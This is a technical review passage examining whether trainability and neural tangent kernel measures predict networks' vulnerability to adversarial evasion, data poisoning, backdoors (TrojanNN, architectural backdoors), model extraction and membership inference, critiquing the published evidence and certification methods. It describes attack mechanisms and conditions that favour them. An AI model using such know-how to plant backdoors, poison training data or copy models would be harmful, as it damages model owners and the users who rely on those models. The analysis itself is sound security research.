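Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS search space to test the score. The Kendall correlation between the score and the networks' robust accuracy was 0.33, so the score ranked about two thirds of network pairs correctly. The best of six general-purpose proxies had a correlation of 0.23.

They also tested MGM, a proxy for ordinary accuracy based on the same kernel mean. Its correlation with robust accuracy was −0.29, so reversing its sign gives a predictor almost as good as the full score, which had a correlation of 0.33. With 223 networks, the standard error of a Kendall coefficient is about 0.045, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of the score's predictive power may come from ranking networks with small average gradients higher.

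Feng and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. But the two are almost perfectly correlated in Wu and colleagues' data, so a general trade-off is unlikely to be the reason. The NAS-Bench-201 designs vary much more in quality than the DARTS designs, and a trade-off might appear only among designs that all work reasonably well.

Among published results, the MGM result probably comes closest to supporting the hypothesis for evasion. Networks with larger average gradients before training tended to be less robust after adversarial training, and MGM's designers intended a high value to indicate faster learning. But the result doesn't show how conditioning relates to robustness. In the two-by-two example, a higher mean goes with a higher condition number, so the same correlation could arise if well-conditioned networks were more robust.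 It could also arise from differences in scale alone.

The score can overrate networks without skip connections. Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random designs from the DARTS space and found that most of the top 100 had no skip connections. They acknowledge that such networks usually do poorly under attack, because vanishing gradients make them difficult to train, and that the score may misjudge them. Skip connections tend to enlarge the gradients in an untrained network, so a score that penalises large gradients will tend to penalise skip connections too. A network without them can therefore score well but still be vulnerable, because it never learns to classify well enough.

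The score did well as a search tool. After adversarial training, the best-scoring of 1,000 random designs had 50.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 43.2 per cent for ResNet-18 and 46.8 per cent for a DARTS network. Finding the design took about 25 minutes. The comparison doesn't include typical random designs from the same space, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the score.

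Feng and colleagues also tested the score on Jung and colleagues' normally trained networks. At a perturbation size of 0.1/255, its correlation was 0.38 for all four attacks. With larger perturbations, the correlation rose under FGSM, weakened under PGD and vanished under AutoPGD and Square. They attribute this to the near-zero accuracy of normally trained networks under strong attacks. That explanation is reasonable, but the score has still not been shown to predict robustness to strong attacks in normally trained networks.

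### Accuracy and size are hard baselines to beat

A Kendall coefficient of 0.33 corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of about 0.5 for normally distributed data. The coefficient for clean accuracy was 0.97 or more in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. The comparison is not entirely fair, because measuring accuracy requires a trained network and the two studies used different search spaces. But normal training takes far less compute than adversarial training, so a developer who has enough compute for it may have little use for the proxy. When Wu and colleagues ran a local search using only clean accuracy, it found designs with 47.8 per cent robust accuracy on average, compared with 48.1 per cent when it used robust accuracy directly.

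Searches based on the kernel did slightly worse, but required no training. A search using the Frobenius norm of the kernel on attacked images found a design with 47.2 per cent robust accuracy, and one using the sum of the eigenvalues found a design with 47.1 per cent. Random search averaged 47.0 or 47.1 per cent, depending on which accuracy it looked up, but each run could look up 150 trained networks. The kernel scores are therefore useful for avoiding bad designs. NASWOT also reached 47.1 per cent, so nothing suggests that the kernel is uniquely informative.

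These searches also don't rule out network size as the explanation. The sum of the eigenvalues is the sum of the squared gradients of all the weights, so it tends to be larger in networks with more weights. Lukasik and colleagues found that simple baselines such as the number of weights were among the proxies that correlated best with robustness. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Jung and colleagues found differences between networks of equal size, but a kernel measure should at least predict robustness better than size does.

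Wu and colleagues compared kernels on clean and attacked images. The scores from attacked images correlated more strongly with accuracy after adversarial training, as their theory would suggest. But they used the Frobenius norm, so this result is also about the kernel's size rather than its conditioning.

A rough calculation suggests that a direct test would usually find the network with the lower $\kappa$ more robust, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In Chen, Gong and Wang's test, the network with the lower $\kappa$ was more accurate in about 71 per cent of pairs. A Spearman coefficient of 0.970 implies that clean accuracy after normal training and robust accuracy after adversarial training rank roughly 92 per cent of pairs the same way. If both figures apply to the same networks and dataset, the network with the lower $\kappa$ must be more robust in at least 63 per cent of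 pairs.

That correlation would come from accuracy, however, so it would not show that $\kappa$ adds predictive information beyond accuracy. A better test would be to compute $\kappa$ for Wu and colleagues' 6,466 architectures before training and compare designs of similar size and clean accuracy. The robustness results are already public, so the main work would be computing the kernels.

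## Do the measures predict poisoning and backdoor attacks?

A poisoning attack works through the victim's own training, so ease of training should matter more directly than it does for evasion. Pang and colleagues argue mathematically that easier training makes networks more vulnerable. Their measurements mostly fit this conclusion, but the argument has serious gaps. A later study links kernel conditioning to backdoors, but it measured the conditioning of the attacker's network rather than the victim's.

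### The argument from a tighter fit

Pang and colleagues start from a bound on how closely stochastic gradient descent fits a dataset. With a constant step size $\eta$ and $T$ steps, the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w) - F(w^*)] \le \frac{\|w_0 - w^*\|^2/(T\eta) + \eta\sigma^2}{2 - \eta L}$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting weights, $w^*$ the best weights, $w$ the weights at a random point in training, and $\sigma^2$ an upper bound on the gradient variance. A smaller $L$ or $\sigma^2$ lowers the right-hand side. Pang and colleagues infer that the searched networks fit their training data more closely. Since a poisoned dataset includes corrupted examples, they conclude that a closer fit reduces accuracy on clean test images more.

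The bound doesn't hold for deep networks in general, because it requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. If training starts at the top of a hill, where the gradient is zero, and there is no noise, the weights never move. The loss then stays high, but the right-hand side of the bound shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), whom Pang and colleagues cite, prove this form for convex losses in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. For nonconvex losses they bound only the size of the gradient, as in the version that Shu and colleagues used to explain fast convergence.

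Even for a convex loss, $L$ has little influence over most of its range. At a step size of 0.025, the initial value in Pang and colleagues' experiments, raising $L$ from 1 to 40 only doubles the bound. The bound becomes infinite at $L = 80$, which is $2/\eta$. Networks reach roughly this sharpness at the edge of stability, so the bound may be useless for much of training. The variance matters more because it enters the numerator directly. But $\sigma^2$ has to hold for the whole run, and the searched networks' variance, very low before training, grew as they trained.

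Comparing upper limits also doesn't establish how the actual losses rank, because one network can have a lower limit than another and still have a larger loss.

The inference from a tighter fit to lower accuracy is no more reliable, because the bound covers clean and poisoned examples together. Suppose that 20 per cent of the examples are poisoned. One network has an average loss of 0.1 on the clean examples and 2.0 on the poisoned ones, and another has a loss of 0.48 on both. Both networks have an overall loss of 0.48, but the first has learned little from the poisoned examples, while the second fits them as closely as the clean ones. Accuracy depends on which examples a network fits, and neither $L$ nor $\sigma^2$ measures this.

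The order in which a network learns might provide a better argument. Genuine labels tend to lie mostly along the kernel's large-eigenvalue directions, which a network learns first. Randomly changed labels follow no pattern, so they spread over all the directions, including those the network learns slowly. A well-conditioned network learns these slow directions sooner, so it would fit more of the changed labels in a given number of steps. If this is the mechanism, the difference between networks should be largest when training stops early and should shrink once every network has fitted every label. Pang and colleagues varied the share of changed labels but not the length of training, so their results can't show whether this happens.

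### Random labels and backdoors in the searched networks

To test poisoning, Pang and colleagues randomly changed the labels of between 0 and 40 per cent of the training images and measured how much accuracy each network lost compared with clean training. The searched networks lost more on average than the hand-designed ones, and the gap widened as the share of changed labels grew. On CIFAR-100, with 20 per cent of labels changed, the gap was 4 percentage points.

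Accuracy before the attack doesn't explain that gap. On clean CIFAR-100 data, the searched networks averaged 79.7 per cent and the hand-designed ones 79.2, but after poisoning the searched networks were about 3.5 points behind. The ImageNet32 results are harder to interpret because the searched networks started more than 5 points ahead and had more accuracy to lose.

Random label changes are a mild kind of poisoning, however. Pang and colleagues define poisoning as a search for the most harmful data, but they tested something closer to ordinary label noise. A network that tolerates noise badly may or may not be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. When Demontis and colleagues optimised the poison, models with larger gradients were more vulnerable than others using the same learning algorithm.

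Pang and colleagues' attempts to repair DARTS also count against the tight-fit explanation. Deepening its cells made it less vulnerable to several other attacks but more vulnerable to poisoning. They suggest that deeper networks are harder to fit to both the clean and the poisoned data, which implies that fitting the training data tightly can protect accuracy.

The backdoor results look stronger. They come from TrojanNN, an attack that starts from a trained network and adjusts the trigger and the weights together. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against most searched networks, while their accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 percentage points. The hand-designed networks were more resistant on all three datasets.

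The size of the gap depended on the attack's settings. TrojanNN designs its trigger to activate particular neurons. As the number of target neurons rose from one to four, the difference in success rate between the two groups shrank, but the difference in accuracy loss tended to grow. Comparing only success rates at four neurons would therefore underestimate the contrast between the groups.

Pang and colleagues interpret this as a greater ability to fit both poisoned and clean data. That explanation is more plausible for backdoors than for random labels, because the trigger marks the poisoned examples. A flexible network can learn one rule for images with the trigger and another for the rest, which preserves its accuracy on clean images. With random labels, nothing distinguishes the corrupted images, and learning them interferes with the real task. A tight fit therefore predicts a smaller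 loss of accuracy under a backdoor but a larger one under label noise. The searched networks show both patterns, but saying that they "fit the data better" doesn't explain why, and Pang and colleagues leave out a detailed analysis of the backdoor case.

### Does fitting better mean learning the backdoor?

A more direct test would keep the architecture fixed and vary how closely the network fits its data. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, did this, and began with a simplified theory. In kernel regression, which describes very wide networks, suppose that the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poisoned examples with label $y$. The output on an input with the trigger then shifts by

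$$\Delta f = \frac{k_0\,y\,m}{c + k\,m}$$

Here $k_0$ is the kernel value between that input and the poisoned examples, $k$ is the kernel value of a poisoned example with itself, and $c$ is the regularisation strength multiplied by the number of training examples. If $k$, $k_0$ and $y$ are all 1 and $c$ is 10, ten poisoned examples shift the output by 0.5. If $c$ is 1, the same ten shift it by 0.91. The model with the smaller $c$ fits its data more tightly, so fewer poisoned examples produce the same shift, as Pang and colleagues would expect. The formula assumes that the poison dominates the response to the trigger and hardly interacts with the clean data.

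Granziol then trained 110-layer ResNets with a penalty on the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. In the kernel model, this penalty reduces the effective number of parameters available to fit the data. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and the backdoor's success rate when 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

| Penalty | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Backdoor success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Backdoor success, 450 epochs |
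|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

A stronger penalty lowered both accuracy and the backdoor's success rate, and longer training raised both. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor rarely worked after 90 epochs, but training for 450 epochs raised its success rate to 71 per cent and accuracy by about 4 points. This is good evidence that, within one architecture, a network that learns the task better also learns the backdoor better.

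Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off between safety and accuracy, but the table gives only slight support for this. The 450-epoch run with the strongest penalty had almost the same accuracy and backdoor success rate as the 90-epoch run with the middle penalty. In the most favourable comparison, longer training gained about 1.4 points of accuracy at the same backdoor success rate.

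Clean accuracy ranks 14 of the 15 possible pairs of runs in the same order as backdoor success, which left little room for a better predictor here. To add to it, a trainability measure would have to predict the remaining differences in backdoor success between equally accurate networks.

The penalty also made the loss less sensitive to changes in the input. This reduced the success of backdoor attacks, much as similar penalties reduced evasion. The experiment therefore supports the idea of a tight fit, but not the idea that a smoother or gentler loss in input space makes a network more vulnerable to attack.

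Granziol's theory also suggests a limit on using input curvature to detect a backdoor after training. For one common kernel, the poison adds curvature of about $(r^2/\ell^4)(\Delta f)^2$, where $r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples, $\ell$ is the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar, and $\Delta f$ is the shift in the output. With $\ell=1$ and $r=0.1$, an output shift of 1 adds a curvature of only 0.01. In the trained networks, too, the backdoor became effective at lower levels of poisoning than were needed for the most curved input direction to reveal the trigger.

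### The kernel of the attacker's trigger generator

In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang and colleagues searched for architectures that are easy to attack even when the victim trains them on clean data. The work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023 as *The Dark Side of AutoML*. Pang and colleagues predict how well the attack will work from the condition number of the trigger generator's kernel, which they compute before any training:

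$$\hat\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);w)}{\partial\vartheta}\,\left(\frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);w)}{\partial\vartheta}\right)^{T}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the target network with random starting weights $w$, and $g$ is the generator with weights $\vartheta$. The average is over images and random draws of $w$.

They computed the measure for 900 random architectures on CIFAR-10. A lower condition number went with a higher attack success rate, a correlation they call strong but give no coefficient for. The condition number had little relation to clean accuracy, which was mostly between 80 and 95 per cent. Accuracy therefore can't easily explain the result, which makes this one of the clearest links between a kernel's conditioning and an attack's success.

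But the derivatives in the formula are with respect to $\vartheta$, the generator's weights. The victim's weights stay fixed, so the measure describes how trainable the *attack* is. By the chain rule, each derivative is the product of two parts:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\vartheta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial x'}{\partial\vartheta}, \qquad x' = g(x;\vartheta)$$

The victim network contributes only the first part, its gradient with respect to the input. A network that is hard to train could still have input gradients that make the generator easy to train.

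The relation to accuracy suggests that the two condition numbers behave differently. Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary $\kappa$ correlates with accuracy in the same design space that the 900 architectures come from. Testing whether the victim's trainability predicts this attack would require computing the ordinary $\kappa$ for those 900 architectures.

The published definition also needs a small correction. It treats the outputs of $f$ as probabilities, which sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. This makes the smallest eigenvalue zero and the condition number infinite. The calculations presumably used the class scores before softmax.

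This backdoor attack is unusual because it requires no poisoned data. The attacker trains the generator against a network that has already learned from clean images, much as an evasion attacker would. The attack differs from ordinary evasion in one test, in which Pang and colleagues kept the generator but retrained the victim network from scratch. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
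|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 94.3 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.1 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| First random design | 91.9 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Second random design | 92.1 | 47.0 | 45.0 |

The same searched design was also the most vulnerable of the four on CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. Part of the weakness seems to come from the architecture, since it persisted with new weights and new data.

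It is much less clear which part of the architecture is responsible. Pang and colleagues tested 32 variants of the design that differed only in whether each of five convolutions used a 1×1 or a 3×3 filter. Attack success ranged from 48 to 87 per cent, while clean accuracy stayed between 91.7 and 94.7 per cent. The most and least vulnerable designs differed in only one filter size. Attack success averaged 60 per cent across the 32 designs, the same as for ResNet-18, and exceeded 70 per cent in only two.

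The 32 designs share general properties such as depth, width and the number of skip connections, so such jumps are hard to attribute to them. Pang and colleagues suggest that certain combinations of filters create "shortcuts" that recognise triggers, but they leave the cause open. They list only one success rate per design, so it is unclear how much of the spread is chance. They also list no condition numbers, so it is unclear whether the measure can distinguish between such similar designs.

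### Proofs of robustness to poisoning

The neural tangent kernel has also made it possible to prove that no poisoning attack within stated limits can change a prediction. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) gives the first such proofs, called certificates, that use a neural network's internal workings rather than treating it as a black box.

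They use the fact that a very wide network trained with a certain loss gives the same answers as a support vector machine whose kernel $Q$ is the network's NTK. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, the prediction for a test input $t$ is

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}\Big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

Training sets $\alpha_i$, the influence of training example $i$, up to a maximum of $C$. A small $C$ means strong regularisation and a loose fit. Poisoned inputs change $Q$, poisoned labels change $y$, and either can change every $\alpha_i$. Gosch and colleagues replace the training process with equations that any optimal set of $\alpha_i$ must satisfy. A solver can then search for the worst result over all the changes the attacker is permitted to make, without retraining the network for each one. If the prediction keeps the same sign in the worst case, it is safe from those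 changes.

Their certificate covers altered inputs and backdoors in graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as scientific papers that cite each other. It can understate robustness because it bounds each entry of the kernel separately. In some experiments, changing the training setting $C$ barely affected accuracy but strongly affected the robustness of different architectures. A measure computed on the architecture alone would not capture this effect on vulnerability to poisoning.

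Flipping labels leaves the kernel unchanged, so the effect can be calculated exactly. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) did this for several network designs in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. The table shows the average percentage of test predictions that stay the same under the worst possible flip of 5 per cent of the labels. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks, reduced here to their two largest classes, and the third graph is synthetic. GCN is a standard graph network, and SGC is the same network without its nonlinearity.

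| Design | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 65.6 | 85.7 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 69.2 | 93.5 |
| GCN with skip connections (PC) | 84.4 | 81.2 | 90.6 |
| GCN with skip connections (α) | 85.2 | 75.6 | 85.6 |

These results do not fit the trainability hypothesis well. Linear networks are generally easier to optimise, yet SGC, which is linear, ranked above GCN on every dataset when Sabanayagam and colleagues averaged over attack sizes. Skip connections, which Pang and colleagues partly blame for the weakness of searched networks, helped on Citeseer and made little difference on Cora-ML. Adding depth to networks with skip connections had little effect or reduced robustness. The ranking of designs also changed between datasets, so no score that ignores the data could predict it reliably.

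But the experiments were small. Cora-ML had only 20 labelled examples, so a 5 per cent attack flipped a single label. The results also varied considerably between random samples, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points for GCN on Citeseer. The exact calculation becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) removed that limit by choosing a very small $C$. If the absolute values in every row of the training kernel sum to at most $1/C$, every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a weighted vote of the training labels, where label $i$ has weight $Q_{ti}$, and the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the prediction.

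For example, suppose five training examples contribute 5, 3, 2, −1 and −1 to a prediction, for a total of 8. Flipping the first label changes the total to −2, which changes the prediction. If the contributions are instead 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which also total 8, the attacker has to flip three labels. Robustness depends on how evenly the influence is spread, not on the condition number of the training kernel.

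With this method, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some CIFAR-10 predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2 per cent of the training set. The guarantee comes from a network that barely adapts to its labels, consistent with Granziol's finding that a looser fit limits poisoning. But it relies on a small $C$, which may not give the best accuracy.

Conditioning does matter when the network trains on a squared-error loss. The weight of each training label in the prediction is then an entry of

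$$(Q + \lambda I)^{-1} Q_t$$

where $Q_t$ holds the kernel values between the test input and the training inputs, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation. The inverse magnifies directions with small eigenvalues. In the earlier two-by-two kernel with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, it multiplies the two directions by about 0.53 and 10 when $\lambda$ is zero, but by 0.34 and 0.91 when $\lambda$ is 1. Without regularisation, a poorly conditioned network can therefore be very sensitive to a flipped label once it is fully trained. That is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, and of what one would expect if training stopped before the network learned the slow directions.

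Mohgaonkar and colleagues' results also depend on regularisation. A common defence splits the training data among many networks and takes a majority vote. With strong regularisation on CIFAR-10, a vote among 10 networks withstood 219 flipped labels for the median correctly classified image, while a vote among 1,000 withstood 173. With weak regularisation, splitting the data among more networks improved robustness.

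All these guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. At width $h$, the error is of order $\ln h/\sqrt h$. This factor is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, but it is multiplied by an unknown constant. The CIFAR-10 network was also very simple, with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, and input features that a separate network had learned without labels.

For language models, the answer also depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes stability, which means that poisoning cannot change the generated text, from validity, which means that it cannot cause a particular harmful change. After poisoning, an agent that makes payments might word its messages differently but still never send money to the attacker. A model that learns readily from a few examples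 could score badly on stability but not on validity, so a trainability measure would need separate tests against each.

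## Do the measures predict model extraction and membership inference?

Model extraction and membership inference both target a trained model that the attacker can only query. Pang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of networks found by architecture search to both attacks to smooth losses and low gradient variance. Ease of training could also affect extraction in another way, because the attacker has to train a copy of the model.

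### What makes a model easy to copy

Suppose a victim model turns a single input number into a score. An attacker queries it at evenly spaced points, a distance $h$ apart, and joins the answers with straight lines. If the size of the score's second derivative never exceeds $L$, the copy's error is at most

$$\frac{L h^2}{8}$$

With one input number, dividing $L$ by four lets the attacker double the spacing, which halves the number of queries. With ten, the spacing doubles along each of them, so the number of queries falls by a factor of about 1,000. The linear classifier described earlier is the extreme case because its score has no curvature. An attacker who sees the score can therefore copy it exactly with 3,073 queries, one more than its number of weights.

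This is the strongest argument that a smoother victim model is easier to copy. But $L$ here measures smoothness in input space, not the smoothness in weight space that helped the victim train.

There are too many possible colour images to cover with evenly spaced queries. Between the queried images, a real copy's predictions depend on its architecture and starting weights, so these also affect how closely it matches the victim. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested 180 attack set-ups against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured agreement, the share of test images to which the copy and the victim give the same label. The attacker saw only the victim's predicted labels.

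When a ResNet-34 copied another ResNet-34, their agreement rose from 79 per cent with 1,000 queries to 93.5 per cent with 45,000. With 1,000 queries, a smaller ResNet-18 copied the same victim better, reaching 82.5 per cent agreement. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the copy's size should suit the attacker's data rather than match the victim.

The victim's accuracy also mattered. With 45,000 queries, copies reproduced 95 to 98 per cent of their victims' correct answers but only 21 to 51 per cent of the victims' mistakes. An accurate victim is easier to match because it makes fewer mistakes.

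Finally, extraction worked better when the victim and the copy had started training in the same way. A small copy trained from scratch on 45,000 generated images agreed with a ResNet-34 victim on 68 per cent of test images when the victim had also been trained from scratch, but on only 51 per cent when the victim had been pre-trained on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 copy pre-trained on ImageNet, the figures were 77 and 74 per cent.

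A victim model's smoothness could influence how complex its function is, and so how many queries an attacker needs, but it doesn't affect the attacker's choice of architecture or starting weights.

### Searched networks as victims and as copies

Pang and colleagues used an attack called Knockoff, which favours queries that cover different classes and for which the victim's prediction is confident and differs from the copy's. They scored each copy by the average cross-entropy between its predictions and the victim's, so a lower score means a closer copy. On CIFAR-10, a copy that gave all ten classes equal probability would score about 2.30.

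When the copy had the victim's architecture, searched networks were easier to copy on all three datasets. That could mean their functions are simpler, or just that a searched architecture is easy to train as a copy. A second experiment on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 queries, helps separate these explanations by pairing each of four victims with each of four copy architectures.

| Copy | ResNet victim | DenseNet victim | DARTS victim | ENAS victim |
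|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.286 | 1.288 | 1.272 | 1.259 |
| DenseNet | 1.509 | 1.245 | 1.115 | 1.050 |
| DARTS | 1.377 | 1.231 | 1.172 | 1.115 |
| ENAS | 1.455 | 1.381 | 1.125 | 1.151 |

In every row, both searched victims have lower scores than both hand-designed ones, so the searched victims are still easier to copy when the copy's architecture is fixed. The average gap between the two groups is 0.29 with a DenseNet copy but only 0.02 with a ResNet copy. Each pair of victim and copy has only one score, so a gap as small as 0.02 may be due to chance.

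The searched networks were no better than the others as copies, with both kinds scoring about 1.25 on average across the four victims. This counts against the idea that extraction works well because the copy trains easily, and suggests that the difference in extraction comes from the victims' outputs. Accuracy can't explain the difference here, since all four victims were 96.6 to 97.0 per cent accurate, but it might on ImageNet32, where the searched networks were more accurate.

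Confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation, because cross-entropy includes the victim's own uncertainty. With two classes, a perfect copy scores 0.33 if the victim is always 90 per cent sure and 0.06 if it is always 99 per cent sure. That difference is about as large as the biggest gaps in the table. Agreement rates would show whether the searched victims are easier to copy or only more confident, but Pang and colleagues don't report them.

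### Adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training can change a victim's smoothness without changing its architecture. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, also used Knockoff, and compared the extraction of ordinary and adversarially trained models on three datasets. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the victims were ResNet-34s, the copies were VGG-16s, and the queries were unrelated ImageNet pictures. The table shows percentage agreement, with perturbation sizes on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

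| Victim's training | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| FGSM examples, 0.10 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| PGD examples, 0.05 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 87.4 |
| PGD examples, 0.10 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| PGD examples, 0.15 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 85.5 |

The adversarially trained victims were easier to copy, especially with few queries. The largest gain was about 8 points with 15,000 queries but less than 3 with 50,000. Across the three datasets, copies of adversarially trained models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of copies of ordinary models. On SVHN, the victims' own accuracies differed by less than half a point, so their accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference in copying.

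If these victim models were also smoother in input space, like the adversarially trained networks in Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, the result would support Pang's explanation of extraction but undermine the explanation of evasion. Smoother models would then be easier to extract but harder to evade, so a developer couldn't use smoothness as a single warning for both attacks.

But Khaled and colleagues did not measure smoothness, and their adversarial training was unusual. They added a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data and retrained, instead of making new examples against the current weights. Standard adversarial training lowers clean accuracy considerably, as in Moosavi-Dezfooli's results, but these victim networks became slightly more accurate. They may therefore be less robust, and less smooth, than the networks in the curvature experiments.

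The attacker also saw the victim's full probabilities. Adversarially trained models tend to be less confident, and a less confident output tells the attacker more about how the victim ranks the other classes. Repeating the attack with access only to the predicted labels would test this explanation. No later study seems to have measured both input smoothness and extraction success on the same victims.

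### Sharpness, pre-training and feature dimension

Liu and colleagues attacked the same pairs of equally accurate models that they used to study sharpness. The attacker had 1,000 images similar to the victim's training data (500 in the data-selection tests on PubFig83), saw the victim's class scores before softmax, and trained a copy with the same architecture. The attacker submitted a newly altered version of each image in each of 100 epochs, so 1,000 images produced about 100,000 queries.

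Models trained on a small set of high-value images were easier to copy than models trained on all the data, and easier than equally accurate models trained on a larger set of low-value images. On CIFAR-10, a copy agreed with its victim 71 per cent of the time when the victim was a ResNet-18 trained on 20,000 high-value images, and 60 per cent of the time when it was a ResNet-18 trained on the full set. The victim trained on the full set was 6 points more accurate, so the advantage attackers gained from an accurate victim in Oliynyk's experiments can't be a general rule.

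The pre-trained models gave a different result. The table shows percentage agreement for copies trained from scratch and for copies that started from the same public ImageNet weights as the pre-trained victims.

| Dataset | Scratch victim, scratch copy | Pre-trained victim, scratch copy | Scratch victim, pre-trained copy | Pre-trained victim, pre-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
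| CIFAR-10 (Swin) | 44.6 | 43.7 | 53.6 | 65.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 38.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 52.9 |
| PubFig83 | 35.8 | 18.3 | 29.9 | 53.3 |

On every dataset, pre-trained victims were harder to copy than victims without pre-training when the attacker trained the copy from scratch, though only barely for Swin. They were easier to copy when the attacker started from the same public weights, because the copy already had most of what the victim had learned before fine-tuning and mainly had to learn the changes made since.

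Sharpness can't explain both sets of results. The models trained on high-value data and the pre-trained models were sharper than their counterparts, yet the high-value models were easier to copy from scratch and the pre-trained models were harder. No property of the victim alone can explain why the order reversed when the attacker changed the copy's starting weights. On PubFig83, that change raised agreement with the pre-trained victim from 18 to 53 per cent, though the victim's sharpness hadn't changed.

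Liu and colleagues propose the dimension of the victim's features as a better explanation for copies trained from scratch. They estimate it with the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the final features along their $i$-th principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance, the ratio is 10. If one has a variance of 91 and the other nine have 1 each, it is about 1.2. A low ratio means that most of the variation lies in a few directions, so a copy has less to learn.

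| Dataset | Low-value data | High-value data | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.5 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (Swin) | 13.9 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 26.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 265.3 | 75.0 | 157.5 | 163.2 |
| PubFig83 | 48.4 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 39.0 |

In all eight comparisons, the victim with the lower ratio was easier to copy from scratch. The sharper victim was easier to copy in only four. The size of the training set doesn't explain the pattern either, because the models trained on high-value data and the pre-trained models both used fewer images than their counterparts.

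The ratio is much worse at predicting the size of the difference. Pre-training nearly tripled the ratio for the Swin, but agreement fell by only 1 point. On TinyImageNet, pre-training raised the ratio by 4 per cent and agreement fell by 8 points. PubFig83 is also an exception in the comparisons with full training sets. A model trained on 5,000 of its high-value images had a higher ratio than one trained on all the images (49.4 against 41.9), yet it was easier to copy. Feature dimension is therefore a promising alternative to sharpness but not an established predictor, and a developer can measure it only after training.

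### Membership inference and distance from the boundary

To test membership inference, Pang and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only predicted labels and judges membership by an image's estimated distance from the nearest decision boundary. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random new one, so guessing would score 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the hand-designed networks' AUCs were close to 0.5, and the searched networks' average AUC was more than 0.05 higher than the hand-designed networks' average.

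They explain that a smooth boundary and low gradient variance let the attacker estimate an image's distance from the boundary more accurately. They also write that a training image's distance is likely to be "below a certain threshold". The attack they cite, from *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), uses the opposite rule and predicts that an image was in the training data if its distance is *above* a threshold. Training tends to push a model's training images away from the boundary, and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also finds that they typically lie further from it than other images. Pang's AUCs are mostly above 0.5 with distance as the score, so the mistake is probably in the wording rather than the experiment.

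Inaccurate distances are a problem for attackers. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the standard search missed the nearest boundary for more than half of the images, and that its result depended heavily on a random starting image. A smoother boundary might make the distances more accurate, but accurate distances are useful only if training images lie further from the boundary than new ones, which depends on how much the model has overfitted.

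### Overfitting as a rival explanation

Even without estimating distances, an attacker can guess that every correctly classified image was in the training data. With equal numbers of training and new images, this guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}})$$

where $a_{\text{train}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracies on the two kinds of image. Pang's hand-designed networks averaged 79.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 test images. If they fitted the training images almost perfectly, as such networks usually do, this simple guess would have an AUC of about 0.60. The reported scores near 0.5 therefore suggest that the test left out much of the evidence available to an attacker.

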